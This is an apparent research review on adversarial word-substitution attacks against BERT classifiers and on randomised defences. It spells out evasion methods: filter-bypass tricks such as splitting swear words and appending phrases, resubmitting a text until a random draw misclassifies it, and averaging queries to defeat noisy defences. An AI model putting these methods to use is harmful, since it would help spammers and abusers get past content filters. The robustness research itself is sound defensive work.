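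### How TextFooler's sentence check lets a text drift

TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text only with the previous one. Its threshold of 0.878 corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, so each swap can turn the sentence vector by up to that much from where the previous swap left it.

Each swap can turn the vector by up to 0.5 radians and still pass the check. Two swaps at this limit in the same direction would reduce the vector's cosine similarity to the original to cos 1, or 0.54, and three would reduce it to cos 1.5, or 0.07, though such a sequence is unlikely. If each turn is at right angles to the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, and five swaps at the limit reduce the similarity to 0.878⁵, or 0.52.

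When Hauser and colleagues removed TextFooler's sentence check, the attack's success rate against undefended BERT rose by only 3.8 percentage points on AG News and 0.9 on Yelp. A corrected check, which always compares the altered text with the original, prevented most of the attacks on AG News and nearly half on Yelp.

Even the corrected check does not reliably measure meaning. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item with different kinds of substitute and recorded the Universal Sentence Encoder's similarity scores. Antonyms lowered the scores about as much as synonyms did, and even random common words left them at roughly 0.80 or more. The scores fell as more words were replaced, whatever the kind of substitute, so the corrected check probably works largely by limiting how many words an attack can change.

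### Success rates under stricter limits

Hauser and colleagues raised both thresholds step by step, using the corrected sentence check throughout and again matching the thresholds for attack and defence. The table gives TextFooler's success rates.

| Word similarity | Sentence similarity | AG News: undefended | AG News: augmented | AG News: both steps | Yelp: undefended | Yelp: augmented | Yelp: both steps |
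|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no limit | 88.79% | 55.58% | 4.49% | 91.40% | 38.46% | 5.04% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 24.95% | 16.11% | 3.31% | 49.22% | 13.74% | 3.90% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.52% | 10.79% | 2.07% | 42.59% | 10.34% | 2.12% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.63% | 7.12% | 1.91% | 25.18% | 7.78% | 2.28% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.51% | 4.50% | 0.99% | 11.09% | 2.87% | 0.71% |

At the strictest setting, TextFooler fools undefended BERT in only 7.51 percent of attempts on AG News and 11.09 percent on Yelp. Augmentation alone lowers both rates to below five percent. This result is better evidence than the combined rates, which come from static tests.

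The 7.51 percent does not measure valid attacks, though, because the group did not ask raters to judge the texts from these runs. Some of the remaining replacements may be ungrammatical forms of the original word. The limits also exclude some good replacements. Hauser and colleagues object to the even stricter limits of 0.90 and 0.98 for this reason, since their own raters accepted many replacements below them.

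### Texts that a detector finds unnatural

In their 2022 paper on textual defences, Wang and colleagues limited how unnatural an adversarial text may look. They trained BERT to distinguish original texts from the output of four attacks, including TextFooler and BERT-Attack. A text's degree of anomaly is this detector's estimate of the probability that the text is adversarial. They then reran the attacks and accepted only texts with a degree of anomaly below 0.5.

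Under the constraint, BERT-Attack's success rate on MR fell from 84.7 to 15.4 percent and TextFooler's from 80.4 to 39.8 percent. A related detector in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gave similar rates, 13.9 percent for BERT-Attack and 35.2 percent for TextFooler. About half of TextFooler's successful attacks therefore still succeed under the constraint, which is consistent with its better ratings from people.

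The detector was trained on texts made by these same attacks, so the drop partly reflects how recognisable their substitutions are. The detector also measures anomaly rather than meaning. In one film review, an attack changed "couldn't have done any better" to "couldn't have done any best". The detector gave this a degree of anomaly of 97.6 percent, but any reader would still understand the praise.

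### When the label survives but the meaning does not

A changed prediction is an error if the original label is still correct, even if the text's meaning has changed. If a bad review still reads as a complaint after the attack, "positive" is the wrong answer, however many details are garbled. A substitution can also keep the meaning but change the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may have this effect.

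In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to judge both the label and the meaning of adversarial texts. They ran nine attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on reviews of up to 50 words. Without seeing the originals, participants first labelled each text as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they compared adversarial texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows the four attacks from the 2021 study.

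| Text | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |

People labelled TextFooler's texts almost as accurately as the originals, though they gave them a middling score for preserving meaning. If people misread altered texts as often as original ones, and an attack either preserves the sentiment or reverses it, then about 4 percent of TextFooler's texts changed their true label, compared with 18 percent for PWWS, 23 percent for BERT-Attack and 43 percent for BAE.

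About 4 percent of TextFooler's attacks are valid if the text must keep its full meaning, but about 96 percent are valid if it must keep only its label. Although the two studies behind these figures used different classifiers and partly different texts, the gap is too large for those differences to explain. BAE does poorly by both criteria. The evidence on labels covers only sentiment, so the result might differ for news topics.

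### What a real attacker needs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that a real attacker, such as a spammer, cares most about getting past a filter, delivering a message and using few queries, and less about keeping the changes small and the style good.

This argument does not justify every attack that fools a classifier. Chen and colleagues still require an attack to preserve the harmful message, and one of their examples is an offensive sentence that PWWS turned into nonsense about a "wassailer". A person who wanted to post the same sentence put a space inside the swear word and added "peace peace peace" at the end. Chen and colleagues combined such tricks into a simple attack. Against a classifier for hateful tweets, it succeeded in 72.4 percent of attempts with fewer than 19 queries on average, while TextFooler succeeded in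 10.4 percent. Against a spam filter, the two attacks succeeded in only 1.1 and 0.2 percent of attempts, respectively. Real attackers may have little use for synonyms, and a defence that only substitutes words prepares a classifier poorly for split words and added phrases.

How natural a text must look depends on who reads it. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that fake news has to convince people after it has passed the filter, so it is less likely to work if readers suspect that someone has altered the text. Morris and colleagues use the example of illegally copied documents to show that some attacks need fewer constraints, because people who download such documents know that someone has altered them and don't care.

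Later attack papers have not settled whether the substituted texts keep their meaning, partly because they still rely on automatic measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) uses the security datasets that Chen and colleagues compiled, but measures quality by sentence similarity, fluency and grammar errors. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) also measures meaning with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which barely distinguishes synonyms from antonyms. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* reports that meaning-preserving changes can mislead misinformation classifiers, though its attacks alter characters as well as words.

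### Training on substitutions of doubtful meaning

In the augmentation step, a copy of an average news item may contain 17 replacements. If each had the same 24 percent chance of being valid as TextFooler's, the copy would keep its full meaning about three times in 100 billion. By the standard Hauser and colleagues apply to attacks, practically none of these copies is valid, yet each keeps its original label. The training only makes sense if a label can still be correct after the text's meaning changes, which is also the main argument for counting the attacks as valid.

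The paper's results suggest that a classifier can usually still recover the label from altered text. Even ordinary BERT, which had never trained on garbled text, classified most texts correctly from the randomly altered copies made in the post-processing step, so those copies must retain most of the information about the label.

If a substituted text only has to keep its label, most of TextFooler's successes are real errors, and the defence addresses a real weakness. But by that standard, many of the replacement words that the 0.5 word-similarity limit excluded from PWWS and BERT-Attack are also legitimate, and the combined defence has not yet been shown to work against them. A defender could add such words to the training data, but would have to choose them carefully. By the calculation above, BERT-Attack reverses the sentiment of nearly a quarter of its texts, and training on those with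 the original label would teach the classifier mistakes.

If substituted texts must keep their full meaning, fewer attacks are valid and the case for the defence is weaker. A defender could then train with closer synonyms, which takes fewer passes over the data. At the strictest setting, post-processing would lower the attack success rate by a further 3.5 percentage points on AG News and 2.2 on Yelp, even on the favourable static test, and would require eight times as much computation per text.

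Researchers also disagree about whether training texts need to be natural. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts easily spotted errors only when the purpose is to make a model more robust. Chen and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that small changes matter more in training than in a real attack. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler texts to the MR training data, BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly, while adding 825 texts from the stricter attack raised it slightly. Averaged over five random seeds, neither addition made BERT significantly more robust. This experiment used stored adversarial texts, so it does not contradict the better results from new random copies in every pass.

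Training a classifier to ignore changed words may also make it ignore changes that matter. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found that certified training against synonym substitution made models more vulnerable to antonym attacks, in which the correct label changes but the model's prediction does not. Antonyms rarely pass the augmentation step's similarity threshold, but a classifier could still learn to give too little weight to single words. Hauser and colleagues did not test whether their augmented classifier still changes its prediction when "good" is replaced with "bad".

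## Attacks on the randomised classifier as a whole

The figure below five percent comes from a static test, in which TextFooler queried the augmented classifier without post-processing. In a direct test, every query goes through the random post-processing step. The noisy scores may lead the attack to change the wrong words, but any text it returns has already fooled the complete system on at least one random draw.

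### Noisy scores and the greedy search

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analyses how noise affects word rankings. Its defence, AdvFooler, adds small random numbers to the vectors inside BERT without changing the words. If the noise is small, the importance that an attacker measures for a word follows a bell curve centred on the word's true importance. The curve is wider when there is more noise or when the classifier's score is more sensitive to it. In one AG News item, the noise changed the top-ranked word from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

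In the invented film review, "superb" had an importance of 0.25, "charming" 0.16 and "cast" 0.02. Suppose a random step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every probability. Only the noise in the deletion scores affects the ranking, because the attack queries the full text once and uses that score for every word. "Charming" then outranks "superb" 26 percent of the time, and "cast" outranks "superb" 5 percent of the time.

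Noise also interferes with the choice of replacement. The attack keeps the candidate with the lowest measured score, which may be a harmless word that scored low by chance. Among 50 candidates with the same true score, the lowest measured score will be about 0.22 below the true score on average. The greedy search never reverses a swap, so a harmless replacement wastes that position in the text.

AdvFooler directly tests how much protection noise alone can give. On AG News, the noise raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 36.8 to 50.1 percent and the average number of queries from 317 to 701. On IMDB, accuracy rose from 11.9 to 49.1 percent and queries from 439 to 2,759. With the noise, 46 to 47 percent of attacks still succeeded.

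### Stored texts and direct attacks on SST-2

In their 2022 paper on textual defences, Wang and colleagues ran static and direct tests of the same random changes. They used BERT on SST-2, the collection of short film review extracts, and tried four ways of altering a text:

- replacing 25 percent of the words with random WordNet synonyms;
- inserting neutral adverbs before verbs;
- replacing one part of the sentence with a language model's prediction;
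- translating the text into another language and back.

The table gives accuracy under attack for a classifier without augmentation.

| Random change | TextFooler: stored texts | TextFooler: direct | BERT-Attack: stored texts | BERT-Attack: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Synonyms | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Adverbs | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
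| Language model | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
| Back-translation | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

Back-translation was the best defence against stored adversarial texts but useless against direct attacks. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the translation network, which is itself open to attack. Another likely reason is that translation software usually gives the same output for the same input, so it adds little noise to the scores. TextFooler could then search for word substitutions almost as easily as it could against BERT alone.

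Random synonyms did better in the direct test than in the static one, which supports the expectation of Hauser and colleagues that noisy scores would make the complete system hard to attack. Clean accuracy was 90.5 percent and accuracy under attack was 74.5 percent, so TextFooler's success rate was about 18 percent. That is far below its 61 percent against undefended BERT, but far above five percent.

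The system in this experiment classifies one altered version of each text, whereas the two-step defence sums the logits of eight. Summing also gives the attacker a clearer signal, because it reduces the noise by a factor of √8 (about 2.8).

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on a classifier trained on randomly masked texts. It masked a fixed number of word pieces in each copy and varied the number of copies. The table gives attack success rates.

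| Masked word pieces | 1 copy | 5 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% |

More copies made the classifier easier to attack in every row. Moon and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent robustness came from obstructing the search. In the static test of the two-step defence, by contrast, raising the number of copies from 4 to 32 slightly increased the share of reverted attacks. The best number of copies may therefore depend on whether the attacker can query the system. *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) found a related conflict in image classifiers, where the settings that gave the strongest mathematical guarantees were not the ones that best stopped black-box attacks.

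### Direct tests of SAFER

SAFER, which is closer in design to the two-step defence, trains the classifier on texts with randomly substituted synonyms, then combines its outputs over many altered copies of each input. Several groups have attacked SAFER directly with TextFooler, including Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) in their benchmark of word-substitution defences, *Searching for an Effective Defender*. The table gives the attacks' success rates. Those for Wang and colleagues are calculated from the reported accuracies.

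| Test by | AG News: undefended BERT | AG News: SAFER | IMDB: undefended BERT | IMDB: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 79.6% | 66.1% | 88.8% | 57.8% |
| Hoang and colleagues | 60.9% | 50.1% | 87.2% | 45.6% |
| Moon and colleagues | 82.1% | 50.6% | 93.5% | 74.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | 86.6% | 3.5% |

On AG News, at least half of the attacks succeeded in all three tests. Li and colleagues summed the logits of 100 copies of each news item. The post-processing step uses the same rule with far fewer copies. Their attacker and defender used different word vectors, which favours the attack, but 50.3 percent of attacks still succeeded when both used the same synonyms.

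These are the closest available tests of the two-step defence, and they suggest that an attack success rate below five percent is unlikely for the complete system. The comparison is inexact because SAFER has no equivalent of the gradient-guided word choice in the augmentation step, and because each group set its own limits on the attack.

The results on IMDB differ widely, although all four groups found undefended BERT about equally easy to attack. Wang and colleagues say their version of TextFooler takes synonyms from WordNet, which their defence also uses for its random substitutions. Matching candidate sets would help the defence, but can hardly explain a gap between 3.5 percent and more than 45 percent. How each group combined the copies may matter more, since a majority vote can stop TextFooler almost completely. Whatever the cause, the very low attack success rates that Wang and colleagues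 report on IMDB, including the one for their own defence, call for caution.

### Averaging over the randomness

Against random scores, the natural adaptive attack is to submit each text several times and average the results, a method called expectation over transformation. If f is the classifier, x a text and t₁ to t_k are k random draws of the defence's alterations, the attack replaces the single score f(t(x)) with

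[ f(t₁(x)) + f(t₂(x)) + … + f(t_k(x)) ] / k

and searches for a text that makes this average favour a wrong class. In the noisy film review, averaging five scores per deletion would reduce the chance that "charming" outranks "superb" from 26 to 8 percent. Averaging twenty would reduce it to 0.2 percent. Hoang and colleagues concede that such an attacker would see roughly the original importance scores, and they leave that test of AdvFooler to future work.

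Wang and colleagues did run an adaptive test with k = 5 on their full defence, which randomises only the texts that their anomaly detector flags. Averaging lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 72.3 to 65.8 percent on SST-2 and from 89.2 to 87.3 percent on IMDB. The table gives all their results as attack success rates, calculated using the defence's clean accuracy on each dataset. In MNLI, the classifier judges how two sentences are related.

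| Dataset | TextFooler: single scores | TextFooler: averaged | BERT-Attack: single scores | BERT-Attack: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 23.4% | 30.4% | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| SST-2 | 21.8% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 35.8% |
| IMDB | 3.4% | 5.4% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| MNLI | 17.7% | 23.3% | 19.6% | 27.2% |

Averaging raised the number of successful attacks by between 21 and 61 percent, a considerable gain for the simplest possible adaptation. Wang and colleagues call the effect quite limited, which is true in percentage points.

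They give three reasons why averaging achieves less in text than in images. An image can change by tiny amounts in any direction, while a text has a finite number of permitted versions. Image attacks follow gradients, and averaging random gradients recovers the right direction. Text attacks try one combination of words after another, so averaging mainly filters out texts that fool the system only by chance. There may be too few texts that fool it reliably for an attack to find one within its query limit.

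The last point is plausible, but the experiment cannot distinguish a shortage of such texts from a weak search. TextFooler and BERT-Attack kept their greedy procedure, which cannot correct early mistakes, so better scores are of limited use to them. Five draws also leave much of the noise, reducing it only by a factor of 2.2.

Averaging may also have helped the attacks more than the table shows. The unmodified attacks stop at the first wrong label, even if the next draw would have given the right one. If the test counted these chance errors as successes but required the averaging attack to make the average of five draws wrong, the averaging attack succeeded more often under a stricter standard.

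These success rates do not transfer directly to the two-step defence. Besides the detector, Wang and colleagues' system used WordNet synonyms, replaced a smaller share of the words and classified a single altered version. Each answer from the two-step defence already combines eight copies, so an attacker who averages five answers is averaging 40 copies, which reduces the noise by a factor of 6.3 compared with a single copy. TextFooler makes an average of 357 queries per AG News text, so repeating each query five times would take about 1,800 queries, and the defender would have to classify about 14,000 copies.

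*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends fixing the random choices and running the attack on the resulting deterministic system. If the attack fails even then, it is probably not working properly, and its failure against the randomised version is weak evidence of robustness. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch how the success rate changes.

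### Random defences for image classifiers

Researchers have tested far more randomised defences for images than for text. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, and one of them, Mixup Inference, closely resembles the post-processing step. It blends the input image with each of 15 other randomly chosen images, classifies each blend and averages the logits. The underlying classifier was 42.5 percent accurate under attack. The defence raised this to 63.4 percent against an attack that ignored the blending, and to about 57 percent against the original study's adaptive attack.

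That adaptive attack had generated several adversarial images separately and averaged them at the end. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending and averaging in every step of the search. This lowered accuracy to 43.9 percent and removed nearly all of the apparent benefit. They advise testers to reduce the noise in the signal during the search, because averaging the results of several failed attacks seldom produces a good one.

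A second defence, ME-Net, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, both during training and when classifying new images. Its accuracy under attack was 35 percent when the attack used one random draw per step, and 15 percent when it averaged over 40 draws. But when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the trained classifier without the random step, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10 percent. Training on randomly altered images apparently made the classifier itself a little more robust. This suggests that augmentation could still help somewhat even if averaging defeated post-processing.

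Text attackers cannot follow gradients through word choices in the same way, so the size of these drops does not carry over to text. The mistake in the original Mixup test is still relevant, because a word-substitution attack can also optimise the wrong objective.

### Training and randomness can work against each other

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that training a classifier to tolerate random changes weakens the protection those changes provide. They call a classifier F invariant to a set of random changes t if

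F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every change t.

If this holds, the random step never alters an answer. It therefore cannot correct a wrong one, and an attacker can ignore it.

They prove the trade-off in a simple model. Each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve of width 1 centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to the input, which initially lowers the classifier's accuracy. Refitting the classifier recovers some of the lost accuracy, and a vote over many random draws recovers the rest. The table gives the results when the attacker can move the input by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1.

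| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |
| Randomness added | 71.1% | 14.3% | 60.9% |
| Randomness added, classifier refitted | 76.0% | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| Refitted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 17.8% | 69.1% |

The attack success rate is lowest where the classifier makes the most mistakes on ordinary inputs. Accuracy under attack is also lower there, so the random step only makes the classifier worse. After refitting and voting, every figure returns to its starting value.

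Experiments on real images showed the same tendency. One defence applied up to six random transformations to each image. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90 percent, but attacks then succeeded almost every time. Random noise also gave less protection after fine-tuning, though the change was smaller.

The argument applies only partly to the two-step defence. Both steps use random substitutions, but attackers also make substitutions, so learning to ignore substitutions is partly the same as learning to resist the attack. In the image experiments, the random changes and the attacker's changes were different in kind. If a classifier gave the same answer for every text that word swaps from the candidate sets could produce, post-processing would have no effect, but an attack limited to those swaps could not succeed either.

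Another result from Wang and colleagues on SST-2 fits this explanation. In direct tests, they compared the random changes with and without training the classifier on texts altered in the same way. For synonyms, training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 74.5 to 77.2 percent. For inserted adverbs, it lowered accuracy from 71.0 to 52.5 percent under TextFooler and from 61.0 to 38.5 percent under BERT-Attack. Training on inserted adverbs teaches the classifier to ignore them, which helps the attacker by making the scores steadier, but it doesn't teach the classifier to handle replaced words. On stored texts, adverb insertion looked slightly better with this training, so a static test would not have shown the damage.

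The results of Hauser and colleagues allow a rougher check. Comparing success rates with and without post-processing gives the share of attacks that the step reverts:

| Attack | AG News: without augmentation | AG News: with augmentation | Yelp: without augmentation | Yelp: with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 87.9% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 85.3% |
| PWWS, restricted | 69.5% | 76.3% | 84.3% | 75.9% |
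| BERT-Attack, restricted | 73.0% | 79.9% | 85.2% | 70.5% |

On Yelp, augmentation lowers the share of attacks that post-processing reverts by 8 to 15 percentage points, as Gao and colleagues would predict. On AG News, it raises that share by 5 to 7 points. Without augmentation, the AG News classifier often misclassifies randomly altered text, so it probably also misclassifies many of the copies that should restore the right answer. Augmentation can therefore also help post-processing by reducing these errors.

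Gao and colleagues think random defences can be useful against an attacker who can make few queries and knows little about the defence. In a blog post on the same work, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, they say they found no evidence that these defences help against attackers with full access to the system. An attacker without full access may also be able to work out the random step and then average over it on their own computer, where they can easily run many queries.

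### Voting hides the scores

Post-processing could count votes instead of adding logits. This would greatly weaken TextFooler by hiding changes in the logits, even if the classifier itself were no more robust. Suppose all eight copies of the film review are labelled "positive". Deleting "superb" may lower every copy's positive logit without changing any label. The vote is still eight to zero, so TextFooler gives the word an importance of zero. Candidate replacements may also leave the vote unchanged, and TextFooler keeps the original word if no candidate lowers the score.

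Li and colleagues compared the two rules on AG News. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8 percent with summed logits and 78.6 percent with votes. For RanMASK, which classifies randomly masked copies, switching from summed logits to votes raised accuracy from 21.5 to 68.6 percent when each copy had 5 percent of its words masked, but only from 37.9 to 47.9 percent when 90 percent were masked. Copies with so few visible words differ more from one another, so their votes are more divided and still give the attack some information.

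Clean accuracy was the same under both rules. Li and colleagues recommend summing logits when testing defences, because they knew of no effective attack on voting systems and the comparison would otherwise be unfair. Moon and colleagues tested their own defence with averaged logits for the same reason. When they switched to voting, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose by 22.2 percentage points on AG News and 20.8 on IMDB. Hauser and colleagues also summed logits, which makes a direct test of their defence more informative, though an operator might prefer voting in practice.

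Some attacks need only the classifier's labels. One kind starts with a heavily altered text that the classifier already mislabels, moves it back towards the original step by step, and keeps the last version before the label becomes correct. Hoang and colleagues' attack of this kind on plain BERT succeeded in 38.1 percent of attempts. Hiding the scores thus made the attack less successful than TextFooler usually is, but still harmful.

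Against AdvFooler, the same attack succeeded in only 5.7 to 15.4 percent of attempts, depending on the amount of noise. Random labels can lead the attack to move the text too far back towards the original, where most draws give the right label. Hoang and colleagues submitted each final text five times and counted the most frequent label. This measure is appropriate for an attacker who needs a text that works reliably, but it underestimates the success of one who can try again. If a text gets the wrong label 30 percent of the time, five submissions produce a majority of wrong labels in 16 percent of cases, but at least one wrong label in 83 percent.

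Randomness can reveal some of the information that voting hides. If the same text sometimes gets one label and sometimes another, an attacker can use the frequency of the wrong label as a score. However, distinguishing a frequency of 5 percent from one of 10 percent with reasonable confidence takes about 200 submissions of each text, and a search like TextFooler's has hundreds of texts to compare.

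### Submitting the same text again

An attacker may not need to improve a text at all. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, describe an attacker who keeps submitting the same input until a random draw gives the wrong answer. This requires only the label. If the system classifies the text correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

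1 − p^N

If the system misclassifies a text 5 percent of the time, p is 0.95. The attacker then has a 51 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of succeeding within 14 tries and a 90 percent chance within 45.

Moon and colleagues found that many successful attacks depend on such luck. They took texts that had fooled their random defence and ran each one through it 1,000 more times. In every run, the defence classified most of the texts correctly. Such a text is of little use to an attacker who needs it to work at a particular moment, but a spammer can send the same message from many accounts.

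How much retries would help against the two-step defence depends on how much the chance of success varies between texts. Stored TextFooler texts on AG News have an average 7.5 percent chance of fooling the post-processing step, but the ten published runs indicate that the chances are very unequal, so most texts would fail every time. Fitting a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities that differ from case to case, to the published average and spread suggests that about 20 percent of the texts would get through at least once in 14 tries, compared with two thirds if every text had the average chance. With 20 percent getting through, the overall success rate would rise from 3.93 to roughly 10 percent without any further search.

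Lucas and colleagues recommend making the classifier deterministic by using the same random seed for every prediction. They tested this on small images with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. When the attacker resubmitted an image repeatedly, the random version's accuracy fell, even with 100 copies per prediction, while the deterministic version's stayed the same. Against gradient-based attacks, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used around five copies. The researchers conclude that the protection came from combining several altered copies, and that varying the copies between predictions added nothing.

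A fixed seed would also stop the same text from getting different labels on different days. But it would remove the noise between repeated queries, which for text classifiers seems to provide part of the protection against score-based attacks. As a compromise, the operator could compute the seed from the text and a secret key. Resubmitting a text would then always give the same answer, while each new candidate in a search would still get its own random draw. An attacker could get around this by adding a full stop or changing an unimportant word, so the operator would also have to limit near-identical submissions.

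## Attacks with other words or stronger search

Both steps of the defence replace words only with those that have a similarity of at least 0.5 to the original in the counter-fitted vectors. An attacker can use words from other sources, such as WordNet or a language model. Augmentation will not have trained the classifier on those substitutions, and post-processing cannot undo them exactly.

Suppose an attacker replaces "superb" in the invented film review with "lavish", and the two words have a similarity of only 0.4. Post-processing may turn "lavish" into "opulent", "sumptuous" or "extravagant", but never back into "superb". It can still help, because it works mostly by exchanging harmful words for less harmful neighbours. "Opulent" may be harmless, but as a neighbour of "lavish" it need not be close to "superb".

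Candidate lists from different sources can have very little in common. Chiang and Lee print three lists of 30 candidates for the word "Sets". The list from counter-fitted vectors includes "Establishes", "Stipulates" and "Gambling". The list from BERT with the word masked includes "google", "first" and "announced", and shares no words with the first list. When the word is left unmasked, as in BERT-Attack, BERT's list shares three words with the first list: "establishes", "determines" and "set".

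Hauser and colleagues restricted PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE to words in the defence's candidate set. No one appears to have published a test of the two-step defence against an attacker who uses other words, so the best evidence comes from similar defences.

### A benchmark that withholds the attacker's synonyms

In their 2021 benchmark, Li and colleagues compared eleven defences, ten existing ones and one of their own, under the same rules. Every attack had to keep within four limits:

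- a sentence similarity of at least 0.84;
- at most 50 candidates per word;
- changes to at most 30 percent of the words on AG News, and 10 percent on IMDB, where texts are almost five times as long;
- at most 50 queries for each word in the text.

The last rule allows 2,200 queries for an average AG News item of 44 words, about as many as a greedy search could use, so it mainly excludes slower and more thorough searches. Li and colleagues tried two of these, a genetic attack and a particle swarm attack, and both did poorly within the limit. The results therefore apply to defences against greedy attacks.

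The benchmark also requires any defence that needs synonyms to find them in ordinary GloVe vectors, not in the counter-fitted vectors from which TextFooler takes its candidates. Even so, about 70 percent of the words in the defenders' set also appear in the attackers' vocabulary, and for those words the attackers' set contains 73 percent of the defenders' synonyms. The share of the attackers' synonyms that the defenders have matters more for a defence and could be much lower.

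The table gives results for BERT on AG News, with accuracy under attack measured on 1,000 texts.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial data augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% |

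Adversarial data augmentation adds real adversarial texts to the training data, so the defender must know in advance which attack to expect. TextFooler succeeded in 58.9 percent of attempts even when the defender had this knowledge. On IMDB, the method raised accuracy under BERT-Attack only from 5.8 to 7.4 percent.

FreeLB needs no list of synonyms. During training, it adds a vector δ to the word vectors X of a text and adjusts δ in several gradient steps to increase the classifier's error L. The classifier f then learns to give the correct label y despite the disturbance. In effect, training minimises the average over all texts of

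max L(f(X + δ), y), taken over all δ of length at most ε.

Earlier work kept ε, the limit on the size of the perturbation δ, very small, for example 0.01. Li and colleagues removed this limit in FreeLB++, so that only the number and size of the steps restrict δ. With 30 steps, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6 to 51.5 percent. A larger perturbation can probably reach the vectors of words that no synonym list would include. Results worsened beyond 30 steps, and Li and colleagues suspect that the perturbed texts had become too unlike the originals.

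FreeLB++ had the best result under TextFooler, but RanMASK outperformed it by almost eight percentage points under BERT-Attack. A defender who tested against only one of these attacks could choose the defence that is weaker against the other.

### What access to the synonyms is worth

Li and colleagues also tested three defences that used the same synonyms as the attacker: SAFER, DNE and ASCC. DNE and ASCC train on mixtures of a word's vector with those of its synonyms. The table gives accuracy on AG News under TextFooler and under TextBugger, an attack that can misspell words as well as replace them.

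| Defence | TextFooler: attacker's synonyms | TextFooler: other synonyms | TextBugger: attacker's synonyms | TextBugger: other synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.1% | – | 23.5% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.2% | 28.2% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 44.2% | 37.0% |

Under TextFooler, SAFER's gain over plain BERT shrinks from 27.5 to 12.7 percentage points when the defender has to use a different set of synonyms. DNE's gain falls from 25.8 to 9.6 points and ASCC's from 19.9 to 9.1. All three defences lose more than half of their gain, even though the two sets overlap considerably.

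The augmentation step might lose a similar share of its gain. With matching thresholds, it raised accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 14.3 to 45.3 percent. If half of that gain disappeared, accuracy would be about 30 percent. This is a guess by analogy, since the three defences each use somewhat different training.

Li and colleagues recommend that future tests always withhold the attacker's synonyms from the defender, because a defender cannot control which words an attacker uses. However, attackers draw on public sources, so a defender could combine WordNet, the counter-fitted vectors and a language model's proposals into one larger candidate set. This would also add more words with the wrong meaning to the training texts and the random copies.

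Knowing the attack may not be enough to defend against it. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports on a competition between detectors of machine-written text. Synonym replacement was among the three hardest attacks to defend against, even though the teams had the code that generated it.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) goes further and leaves synonym-based defences out of its benchmark. On SST-2, with TextFooler's default settings, undefended BERT was 6.6 percent accurate under attack. FreeLB, with five steps and a loose limit on δ, reached only 8.6 percent, far less than the 2021 benchmark would suggest. However, the dataset was different, and the default settings do not cap the share of changed words.

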